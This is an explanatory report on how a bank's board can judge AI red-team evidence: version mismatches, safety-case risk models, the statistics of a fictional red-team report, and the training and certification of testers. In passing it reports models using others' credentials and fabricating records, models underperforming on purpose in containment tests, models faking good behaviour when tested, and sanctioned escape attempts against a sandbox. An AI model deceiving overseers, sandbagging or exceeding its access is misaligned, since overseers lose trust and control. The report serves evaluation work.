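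Developers often give outside testers an early version of a model so that the results arrive before the launch. According to thezvi, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In that case the test probably overstated the released model's ability. Changes can also make a system more vulnerable to attack. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and that it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A good result for an earlier model would have been a poor guide to the new ones, and a test from before the adjustment would not show whether the adjustment worked.

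A report that refers to "an early version", or names a product without a version number or test date, may describe a different system from the one the bank is about to launch. The bank should ask for the version number and test date and compare them with the system it plans to launch. After any change to the model, the filter or the instructions, its testers can replay their saved attacks in an afternoon, but they also need time to try new ones. Because the bank rents its model, it should get the supplier to promise notice of changes. It could also send the same few hundred prompts every night to detect changes the supplier doesn't announce.

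### Tests that differ from real use

Even when testers have the right version and the right safeguards, their conversations may differ from those of customers, who may send forty messages where a tester sends one. The simplest sign of this problem is a report that doesn't compare the test with real use, for example in conversation length, available tools and the mix of requests.

Developers can build tests from past failures. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks and turned the failures it had observed into new tests, meant to match the length of real tasks. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. If other developers find the same, that would be good evidence that such tests reflect how models behave in use. But tests built from past incidents can't cover a failure that has never happened, and the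 UK AI Security Institute calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring of real use and automated auditors that search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture such behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

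If a difference remains, the supplier can narrow its claim. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. The bank's supplier might claim only that four testers spent two weeks on the 3 March version and recovered no account numbers, with the filter on and in conversations of up to 20 messages. The claim would also state that these testers found three of five planted leaks.

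## Judging a red-team report

A claim as narrow as "four testers spent two weeks and recovered no account numbers" is honest, but the board can't use it to estimate how much harm a launch would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could get from red-team results to such an estimate. In its hypothetical example, a developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm from releasing the model with its safeguards stays below a threshold, T.

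### From hours of attack to expected harm

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm, such as writing a computer virus. Each red-team member then tries to get the model to fulfil as many as possible. A grader scores the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled for her after each hour of work. The curve shows jumps that an hourly average would hide. For example, a tester might get three answers in ten hours, then find a good method and get forty more in the next two.

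The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds hours to their record instead. Another red team estimates how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team cannot use.

The developer then combines the curves with estimates of how many people attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how likely an attempt is to succeed after a time t (p(t)), and how long people are willing to spend (with density f(t)). The expected yearly damage is

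R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The harm the assistant adds is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's formula for R with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which is evidently a slip.) The red team's result enters the calculation through p(t). If a novice would need 30 days with an unguarded assistant, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 60, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 90 days instead of 30.

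An invented example shows how much depends on those 60 days. Suppose 20 novices a year try to write a destructive virus, and those who keep trying long enough each have a 10 per cent chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Safeguards that take 60 days to evade | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |
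| Safeguards that take 30 days to evade | 60 | 12% | 0.24 |

If each success does $50 million of damage, safeguards that take 60 days to evade leave an added risk of $3 million a year. If a better tester would have needed only 30 days, the added risk is $10 million a year. If the most added risk the developer will accept, T, is $5 million a year, it would release the model based on the 60-day result but not the 30-day one.

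### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model and concede that some are false, though they think a developer can make each one conservative. One is that the assistant changes only how long an attempt takes, not how many people try or how much harm a success does. Another is that attempts are independent, which stops being true when somebody publishes a jailbreak.

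To deal with published jailbreaks, the developer keeps the red team working after release, lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that take a few days to carry out, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

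The argument also depends on the testers being, on average, better at evading safeguards than novices. The developer cites their technical credentials, their bonuses for success, their access to everything a novice could use, and their lack of shares in the company. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others. These arrangements are sensible, but they concern the testers' motives and opportunities more than their skill. On the university network, holders of the same certificate had very different scores. A positive control would be better evidence.

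Relying on a red-team report also means assuming that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. Part of the evidence for this was that the language models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Newer models recognise tests more easily, so a developer would have to argue the point again for them.

### Guidance and early practice

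The example, which several staff of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote, follows the institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. That guidance sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. As Clymer and colleagues apply it, the developer states which attacker and which harm the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and then uses the results to argue for a conclusion. The order matters because a developer who chooses the requirement after seeing the results can always find one that the model meets.

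The plan does not make two developers' results comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. Its first principle is comparability across companies.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for an earlier stage, during training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese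 news report, several senior managers should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run.

In such a case, the red team attacks the developer's own containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to use versions of the model saved during training to look for gaps in its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) and in every service it could reach. The guidelines don't cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and reported that teams of its strongest models were continuously trying to escape and reach the live internet.

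If these models fail to escape, the containment may be sound, or the models may have underperformed on purpose. The sandbagging experiments show that a model can do this, and the attacking models here may share the faults of the model the sandbox is meant to contain. OpenAI could partly check the test by leaving a known gap in a copy of the sandbox and counting how often the models find it.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's guidelines, which also ask staff to record dissent and managers to account for the remaining risk, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The doubt seems right for less advanced systems too. A developer can complete a list of good practices without showing that the risk is low.

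### Expert judgement in the argument

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues lists expert assessment as the only evidence at five points and as part of the evidence at two more. Experts judge that the harm can come about by only one route, that the requests represent it, and that the values in the risk model and both sets of modelling assumptions are cautious.

Some of this judgement is unavoidable. No experiment can establish that a set of requests covers what a future criminal will ask, and nobody can ethically measure how many people would keep working on a destructive virus for 90 days. A specialist may see that a jailbreak for one question would work on a hundred others without being able to explain how they can tell. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments with a long history in safety-critical industries,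 and an argument can be defensible without ending in a number. Sometimes a number adds nothing. If evading the safeguards clearly takes longer than the time the assistant saves, Clymer and colleagues expect experts to see this without a risk model. They call their own a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and readers could mistake a guess for a measurement when they see its output.

But nobody can check most of these judgements. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but experts on rare catastrophes almost never do, so neither they nor their readers learn how far to trust them. Even if each of the five judgements had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and they were independent, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time. The conclusion might survive one mistake because of caution elsewhere, but if the same few people made all five judgements,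 one blind spot could affect them all. When Anthropic published some sketches of safety cases, it wrote that a full safety case would need far more detailed quantitative assessments and should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

Kaur's calculations support counting test results wherever a test can be large enough to settle the claim. No feasible test is large enough for very rare failures, so other evidence is needed. That evidence may include structured expert opinion, though Kaur notes that nobody has yet worked out how much such opinion should change anyone's beliefs.

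The bank can reasonably accept expert judgement about whether a test is relevant, but not in place of something the supplier could have counted. If the bank asks how many attacks got through, for example, the supplier should give a number rather than say that its experts consider the filter robust. The bank should also ask the experts to write down their estimates and disagreements before they see the results.

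### What developers disclose

Published reports rarely give exact counts of both failures and trials. Kaur reviewed nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models, and found only one result that included both. It appears to be Claude 2's four failures in 328 prompts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the failure rate per prompt. None of the nine documents reported how far results on similar prompts depended on each other. For one of the four prompts that Claude 2 failed, about half of the sampled responses went wrong, so responses to the same prompt were clearly related.

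Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the finding may not describe what developers disclose in late 2026. Readers of a newer document can repeat the main check in a few minutes by checking whether it reports the numbers of failures and trials in the same unit.

Kaur also proposes a 22-item template for reporting a test that found nothing, to be completed for each kind of harm. The developer already has the data for most items. The table in the next part gives a shortened version, filled in for a fictional report.

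### One report, checked

Suppose the bank's supplier has tested a new filter meant to block requests for money-laundering advice and summarises the results: "Eight independent experts found no universal jailbreak. Successful attacks fell by 75 per cent. The model is safe for financial services."

According to the appendix, eight contractors each spent 40 hours in the chat window, looking for one method that would get answers to all ten questions on a list. Separately, a program sent each of 2,400 prompts to the model once with the old filter and once with the new one. An automated judge counted 115 successes with the old filter and 29 with the new.

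| Item in Kaur's template | The 2,400 prompts | The eight contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Money-laundering advice; ordinary customer | The same |
| Procedure | Fixed list | People adapting their attacks |
| Unit of trial | Prompt | Campaign |
| Trials and successes | 2,400; 115 before, 29 after | 8; 0 |
| Replies per prompt | 1 | Does not apply |
| Dependence between trials | Families of 25, correlation 0.1 | Worked separately |
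| Effective number of trials | About 706 | 8 |
| 95% upper limit with the new filter | 1.6%, before allowing for families | 31% |
| Smallest effect the test was designed to detect | Not given | Not given |
| Success rate on a system known to be unsafe | Not given | Not given |
| Success rate on an acceptable system | Not given | Not given |
| Strength of evidence the decision needs | Not given | Not given |
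| Similarity to real use | Not given | Not given |
| Results on unfamiliar kinds of attack | Not given | Does not apply |

The eight contractors' campaigns all failed, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of another such campaign succeeding is at most 31 per cent. Their 320 hours without success suggest a mean time to success of at least 107 hours, if the chance of success per hour stays constant. Both figures apply only to attackers like these eight.

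The bank can't tell how good the contractors were, because the supplier never gave them a system with a known universal jailbreak. If the new filter had a weakness that each contractor had a 75 per cent chance of finding, at least one of the eight would almost certainly have found it. If each had only a 10 per cent chance, there was a 43 per cent chance that all eight would miss it.

The supplier's definition of "universal" also matters. According to the appendix, the best contractor found a method that worked on seven of the ten questions. The supplier can truthfully report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but a fraudster may need only one answer. The bank should ask for each contractor's log, showing when the model answered each question. Without the logs, nobody can draw the curves that Clymer and colleagues use to estimate risk.

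The supplier wrote 96 prompt templates and made 25 versions of each. With a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so the 2,400 prompts carry about as much information as 706 independent ones. The flagged rate fell from 4.8 to 1.2 per cent, a fall of 3.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for this fall is roughly 1.8 to 5.4 points, compared with 2.6 to 4.5 if all the prompts had been independent. Both intervals exclude zero, so the fall is statistically significant either way.

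The supplier compared the judge's verdicts with those of its own staff and found that the judge flags 90 per cent of real successes and 1 per cent of failed attacks. Correcting for these errors lowers 4.8 per cent to about 4.3 per cent and 1.2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. By this estimate, only about five of the 29 flagged replies are real successes.

The correction helps the supplier, since a fall of 75 per cent becomes one of about 95 per cent. But the corrected success rate for the new filter depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of failed attacks instead of 1 per cent, the corrected success rate is 0.8 per cent, more than three times as high. Measuring the false positive rate to within a quarter of a point would require checking about 6,000 failed attacks by hand. The bank would do better to have somebody read the 29 flagged replies.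 The fall in percentage points is much less sensitive to the false positive rate. It is about 4 points at either rate, provided the judge makes the same errors with both filters.

According to a footnote in the appendix, the supplier's engineers trained the new filter on the 115 attacks that had succeeded. Clymer and colleagues warn against this because a safeguard can become fitted to the red team's strategies. They make an exception where the training copies the repairs the developer will keep making after release. The supplier has shown that the filter now stops many of the attacks it was trained on. To find out whether it stops new ones, the supplier would have to write new templates and keep them from the engineers.

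The supplier tested a version dated 3 September, without the bank's instructions or its record-lookup tool. It doesn't say whether it released the same version, how often the model's output mentioned being tested, or whether anyone checked that complying with each of the 2,400 prompts would be harmful.

### What the board can conclude

If the appendix is accurate, the board can rely on these claims:

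- In the version of 3 September, eight people working separately for 40 hours each found no method that answered all ten questions.
- Another campaign by somebody drawn from the same pool, with the same time and access, has at most a 31 per cent chance of finding one, with 95 per cent confidence.
- On the supplier's own prompts, the new filter lets through fewer attacks than the old one. The real success rate fell by about 4 points, if the judge is equally accurate with both.
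- One method gets answers to seven of the ten questions, so the filter can fail. The bank can check this by replaying the saved attack.

The evidence does not show that no universal jailbreak exists, or that finding one would take a fraudster any particular number of hours. It does not support a success rate of 0.2 per cent in real use, because the prompts were not drawn from real use and the engineers had trained the filter on some of them. It also does not show that this model is safer than a competitor's, because nobody tested a competitor's model.

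The tests do not support the claim "safe for financial services", because they all concerned money-laundering advice. The bank worried most that the assistant would give one customer's details to another, and the supplier did not test for that.

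## Training and qualifying testers

The bank's supplier called its eight contractors experts but gave no evidence that they were good at finding flaws. Testers usually point to experience, and all twelve security professionals Happe and Cito interviewed did so. But experience improves judgement a great deal in some occupations and hardly at all in others.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree, set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well, because there are usually signs before a burning building collapses. People who pick shares do not, because a share's price would already reflect any public information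 that predicted it. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise appears only under particular conditions.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel sure of his predictions.

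### Feedback on hits but not on misses

A tester who gets an AI assistant to reveal a planted account number knows at once that her attack worked. If she gives up on the assistant's record-lookup tool after an hour, she seldom learns whether the tool was sound or she attacked it badly. If the assistant has 20 flaws and she finds six, she learns nothing about the other 14.

A tester may become very good at making attacks work but remain poor at judging when there is nothing left to find. A clean red-team report depends on that judgement, which the tester has had the least chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

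Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Red-teamers have a milder version of this problem, because finding flaws where they usually look reinforces the habit of looking there. If an automated judge counts harmless replies as successes, testers will also learn attacks that don't work.

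It is less clear whether language models provide regular enough cues. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways people don't predict, and that the reasons are often hard to find. But one competitor's simulation attacks worked against nine models, so some regularities exist, though they may not last or carry over to stronger models. A tester who trained on last year's models may therefore be overconfident.

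### How penetration testers learn now

Nine of the twelve professionals in Happe and Cito's study had a bachelor's degree in computing or a related field, and all nine had gone on to a master's. The professionals recommended two or three years of ordinary IT work before moving into security, and all twelve thought they had to keep learning.

*Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on interviews with senior staff at 18 organisations, nearly all of them red teams. These employers cared less about degrees than about curiosity and evidence of hands-on work, such as a blog post, a published vulnerability or a small open-source tool. At least one preferred people with a background in chemistry, engineering or photography, because they knew how to examine a system and work out how its parts interact. Many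 would rather train such recruits than hire specialists, and one rotated its apprentices through several security teams over two years. Of the 294 organisations approached, 18 took part, so they may not be typical.

Testers also learn from what others publish, but the best material may reach them late. Eleven of DSIT's interviewees mentioned undisclosed tools and methods as a competitive advantage. Firms sometimes release a tool after using it privately for a while, and by then defenders may be catching up.

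Capture-the-flag contests fill part of this gap. Players solve security puzzles, and each solution reveals a "flag", usually a short piece of text, that proves success. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) describes how these contests began as entertainment for hackers and became a common tool for teaching and recruitment. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a puzzle is often a disguised version of a real vulnerability, rebuilt by its discoverer so that others can learn the technique. Happe and Cito's interviewees found that skills from contests helped them at work, and vice versa.

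Researchers know less about how well such exercises teach. Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek, in *HackEd*, compared 31 popular online hacking exercises with the practices that research on learning recommends, and interviewed the organisers of 15. An earlier poster on the project, also titled *HackEd* (Zhang, Votipka and Mazurek, 2020), reported that evidence for the exercises' effectiveness was limited. *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (2022) compared the two kinds of exercise in an introductory university course. The contest-style exercises motivated students significantly more, but exam scores did not differ significantly. Exam questions may be a poor measure of whether somebody can find an unknown flaw.

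Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, observed 37 beginners trying to exploit 51 vulnerable programs, and note that beginners often become frustrated and quit. If only the most persistent people stay, good testers will tend to have played many contests even if the contests taught them little. Doupé, Wasinger and Shoshitaishvili, in *Open Cybersecurity Education*, report that more than 50,000 people have solved at least one challenge on their free platform, pwn.college. That many learners can expose faults in the teaching material, but an employer can't tell from the figure how skilled they become.

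Contests provide the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. But a player knows from the start that the puzzle has a solution, so she gets no practice deciding whether a system has a flaw.

### What qualifications examine

UK Government Security's guidance *Penetration testing*, summarised in the table, links levels of skill to particular qualifications. CHECK is the government's scheme for testing public-sector systems, CREST is a non-profit industry body, and the OSCP is the certificate that several of the professionals on the university network held.

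| Level | What the tester should be able to do | Qualifications given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Explain the main ideas and use a few tools | None required |
| Working | Run basic tests from written guidance, and complex ones under supervision | OSCP, CHECK Team Member |
| Practitioner | Lead complex tests, adapt to findings, investigate missing results | CHECK Team Leader, CREST Certified Simulated Attack Specialist |
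| Expert | Set policy, run testing services, develop other testers | CREST Certified Simulated Attack Manager |

An expert differs from a practitioner mainly in management, so the bank shouldn't assume that an expert will find more flaws. The requirement most relevant to a clean report is that practitioners investigate when an expected result doesn't appear.

The syllabus of the Cyber Scheme, a UK examining body, includes several skills that would make a tester's report easier to judge. Testers should recognise false positives and false negatives, keep structured records that include their tools' output, and combine separate weaknesses into one attack. They should be able to explain which kind of attacker would exploit each problem and how difficult that would be. They also have to present their results in a written report and in person.

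These are sensible things to examine, but neither the syllabus nor the government's description gives figures for how many flaws people at each level find. The evidence from the university network is discouraging, since OSCP holders' scores varied widely. Employers seem to have similar doubts, as DSIT's interviewees valued certificates for experienced staff only where regulated testing required them, and otherwise wanted at least six years in the industry. Yet the experiment with 30 code reviewers suggested that years of work may not predict results well either. Kahneman and Klein's conditions offer a reason, since reviewers rarely hear about the flaws they overlooked.

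An examining body could test whether its certificate predicts performance by giving past candidates doctored and clean systems and comparing their results with their exam marks. It should include people who failed the exam, because otherwise it could not tell whether they would have done just as well. It would also need to repeat the comparison as models change. DSIT's interviewees mentioned certificates valid for two or three years, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

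### What testing AI adds

Security testers and AI testers tend to lack each other's skills. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* draws on a review of 69 papers about security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none covered planning the engagement, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect record of what teams do, but the gap would matter to the bank. A language-model specialist might persuade the assistant to ignore its instructions without noticing that the record-lookup tool accepts any account number. A penetration tester might notice that flaw but not know how to manipulate the model that calls the tool.

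*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that the two groups should merge. It acknowledges critics who fear that treating AI red teaming as a branch of security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. It replies that attackers look for the easiest way in, whichever kind of component it goes through. This reply is convincing for the bank's purposes, and the bank can put both kinds of tester on its team without waiting for the professions to merge.

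The team also needs somebody who can do statistics. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 study in which researchers asked statisticians and experts in research methods how many cases various experiments would need. Even these experts, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose badly when they followed their intuition instead of rules they knew. The researchers recommended calculating the number. A red team should also calculate how many prompts it needs, even if 500 feels like enough, and allow for related prompts and the judge's mistakes.

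For harms outside computing, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends consulting chemists or virologists about weapons and psychologists or sociologists about harm to users' minds and relationships. By the same reasoning, a product for children needs a specialist in child protection, and the bank needs testers who speak its customers' languages and know how fraudsters approach them. Much of this expertise is what Collins calls collective knowledge, so a glossary or briefing note won't replace it. These specialists have fractionated expertise too. A virologist can tell whether an answer would help somebody grow a virus, but may be bad at getting a model to give that answer. She should work alongside an experienced attacker and help set the goals as well as judge the replies.

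Testers who work with disturbing material also need protection. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* advises teams to limit testers' exposure to it and help them recover afterwards.

### When programs take over the routine work

Red-team consultants have traditionally spent some years on ordinary security tests before moving to harder work. DSIT's interviewees feared automation would remove this stage. One expected to see "people who don't have the years behind them to push back" against a client. Others had seen staff use AI tools to hide gaps in their knowledge, which became apparent in performance reviews and job interviews. But some hoped better tools would let people enter the profession without so many years of routine testing.

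The interviewees were also deeply sceptical that AI could replace skilled testers, but they had a commercial interest in that view and gave it in early 2025. Since then, an AI agent has outscored most of the professionals on the university network, and newer models have taken over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. The interviewees' worry about apprenticeship is therefore more pressing now than when they raised it.

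Contests have the same problem. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* argues that a beginner who has a model solve a puzzle gets the flag without understanding the weakness, and may think she has learned something. Experienced staff can also lose skill. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people who supervise an automated system become more passive and less vigilant.

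Automation could also show apprentices what they missed. A firm could have an apprentice test a system by hand for two days, then run its program on the same system and compare the findings. She would learn about flaws that she would never have heard about on an ordinary job. An instructor would have to check the program's reports first, since some will be wrong, and the comparison won't reveal flaws that the program also misses. The two days also cost money, and DSIT's interviewees said that firms in this market compete aggressively on price.

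### Practice that reveals the misses

A firm can give an apprentice more complete feedback by having her test systems with planted flaws. She tests several versions of an assistant, some with no planted flaws, and says which she thinks are flawed. The instructor then tells her the answers. For every flaw she missed, they use her notes to work out whether she never tested for it, misread a reply, or noticed something odd and didn't pursue it. She might need a wider list of attacks in the first case and more patience in the last. The firm should keep some flaws secret to measure her progress, because she will soon remember the ones it has shown her.

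Predictions make her confidence measurable. Before each attack she writes down the probability, p, that it will work, and afterwards records the outcome, o, as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score is the average squared error over n predictions:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / n

A lower score is better. If a tester gives ten attacks an 80 per cent chance each and five succeed, her score is 0.34. If she had given each a 50 per cent chance, it would have been 0.25. She should also predict whether each practice system contains a flaw she hasn't found, because a report of no flaws depends on that judgement. The firm will need dozens of predictions before it can trust the results, because even a tester whose 80 per cent predictions come true 80 per cent of the time in the long run could get anything from 13 to 19 successes in 20 attempts. Kahneman's experience with officer candidates also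 suggests that people may remain overconfident even after seeing their scores.

On real jobs, two testers can give each other feedback by working separately and then comparing results. P1 and P4, for example, could each have learned from the other about flaws they had missed on the university network. The testers can then sit together and show each other how their attacks worked. The laser builders Collins studied needed this kind of contact because written instructions were not enough.

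Some of what experts know can still be written down if someone asks about it in the right way. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the cues with nurses at another hospital, the researchers turned them into a training course.

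An instructor could similarly ask the bank's tester what she saw on the afternoon she noticed the joint accounts, instead of asking how she finds leaks in general. People often can't explain their decisions accurately afterwards, so the tester should write short notes as she works, recording what she expected, what happened, and why she dropped a lead.

Written rules can even be more accurate than the person whose judgements they imitate. In a study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein discuss, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they were more consistent. Red teams could therefore use fixed written criteria for repetitive judgements, such as whether a reply contains usable advice on money laundering.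 Fixed criteria are less suited to finding new attacks, since a formula needs many similar cases and stable conditions.

Before signing a clean report, the team can hold what Klein calls a premortem. The testers imagine that the assistant has launched and leaked customers' details, and each spends two minutes writing down how it happened. The leader reads out one reason, then the others take turns reading theirs. People find more faults in a plan when they treat its failure as certain, and a junior tester may find it easier to mention a lead that everybody else dropped.

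## Who should test, and who should check the testers

The bank needs a red team for only two weeks, but testers have to practise all year to stay skilled. Another organisation therefore has to employ them between jobs, and that organisation largely decides what they may examine and publish.

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) classify testers by their independence. In first-party testing, a company assesses its own product. In second-party testing, it contracts outsiders to do so. Third-party testers have no contract with the company, for example because a government appointed them. By this classification, the eight contractors whom the bank's supplier called "independent" were second-party testers. Groves and colleagues admit that the distinction is not always clear in practice, and many people call any outside tester a third party.

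### Where testers keep their skill

The table compares five kinds of testing organisation. It describes usual arrangements, and a particular contract may differ.

| Testers | Access | Independence | Pay | Continuity of skill | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Widest, often including the model's internals | Lowest | Salary, often with company shares | High while staff stay | Employer decides |
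| Contractors | Whatever the contract allows | Limited by the hope of repeat work | Fee from the developer | Good in a stable firm, poor in a team hired for one job | Client usually decides |
| Government institute | Negotiated, sometimes with safeguards off | No fee from the developer, but may need its cooperation | Public salary | Good if it can keep its staff | Fairly wide, except for secrets |
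| Non-profit evaluator | Negotiated | Depends on its funders | Grants or fees | Good, but a few departures can end it | Depends on the access agreement |
| Open contest | Usually the product or a copy of it | Entrants owe the developer little, but it may sponsor the prizes | Prizes | Low for the organiser | Contest rules decide |

Developers' own teams are best placed to learn. They can train the model, read the filter's design and see how the product fails in real use. They can sit beside colleagues and watch how an attack works, much as the Glasgow physicists learned from their visitor from Moscow. But they work for the company that wants to launch the product, and they may share its engineers' assumptions about where the weak points are.

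Contractors who work for several developers see more kinds of system, but confidentiality clauses may stop them using what they learn from one client in their work for the next. The security firms that the UK government interviewed in 2025 also treated their best methods as a competitive advantage. Skill can therefore build up inside a firm without reaching the rest of the field. If a supplier assembles eight freelancers for one week, no firm retains the skill they develop.

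A government institute can run the same test on models from competing companies, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its simulated networks. Its staff can then compare an odd result from one model with the results from the others. Non-profit evaluators can do this too, and some work unusually closely with the developer. Transluce, for example, agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI.

Contests attract people nobody would have thought to hire. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one entrant supplied all 63 attacks in the most widely usable group. The organisers kept the transcripts, but not the skill that produced them. Contests also suit finished products better than secret designs, which developers are unlikely to show to hundreds of strangers.

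The bank would do best to use both the supplier's own team and outside testers. The supplier's team could search with full access, and the outside testers could then repeat part of the search with the same access and publish any disagreements.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

Most clients can't judge a red team's skill themselves. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to help them in the UK. It estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance there and calls the quality of their services unclear. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one.

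The government could support a profession, in which a body certifies or registers people who have the right skills. It could encourage certificates for processes, such as a quality mark for a firm's method of auditing for bias. Or it could rely on accreditation, in which UKAS checks that a whole firm is competent, impartial and consistent.

DSIT began with people, mainly because the other two routes, certifying processes and accrediting firms, depend on technical standards that are new or missing. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and would make the method harder to update. Firms also combine methods differently for each client. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, the scheme for IT products, it takes six months to a year on average. Accreditation has similar problems, since firms' services vary widely and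 few standards cover them. UKAS was piloting accreditation only for bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

DSIT thought it premature to set up a regulated body for the profession, and asked first for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information testers need from clients. Auditors might be the first to get a professional certificate, because auditing is relatively mature.

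This order makes some sense for red teaming, where methods change quickly and much of the skill belongs to individuals. But the benefits DSIT expects are greater client confidence and more business for firms with certified staff, and it offers no evidence that certified people find more flaws.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do this work, initially for one year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (which is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research organisation where Groves works. In the first year they are to produce the skills framework, the code of ethics with a process for registration, and the information requirements. They will also recommend data standards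 and ways to make UK qualifications usable abroad.

Some members of the consortium have an interest in the outcome. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared, and in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* it says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. It could gain members if it ends up running the register. BSI already offers a service that audits algorithms. People who know enough to design such a scheme will often have such interests, so the consortium should publish the objections it receives and its reasons for rejecting them.

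### Whether certificates help, and whom they shut out

For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 auditors, model evaluators and people involved in standards or training. Nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation.

The interviewees also gave reasons why certificates might fail. A client who can't judge a tester may be no better at judging the tester's certificate. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. Experienced testers with plenty of work have little reason to take another exam. If they don't take it, a certificate could even become a sign that its holder is new to the field.

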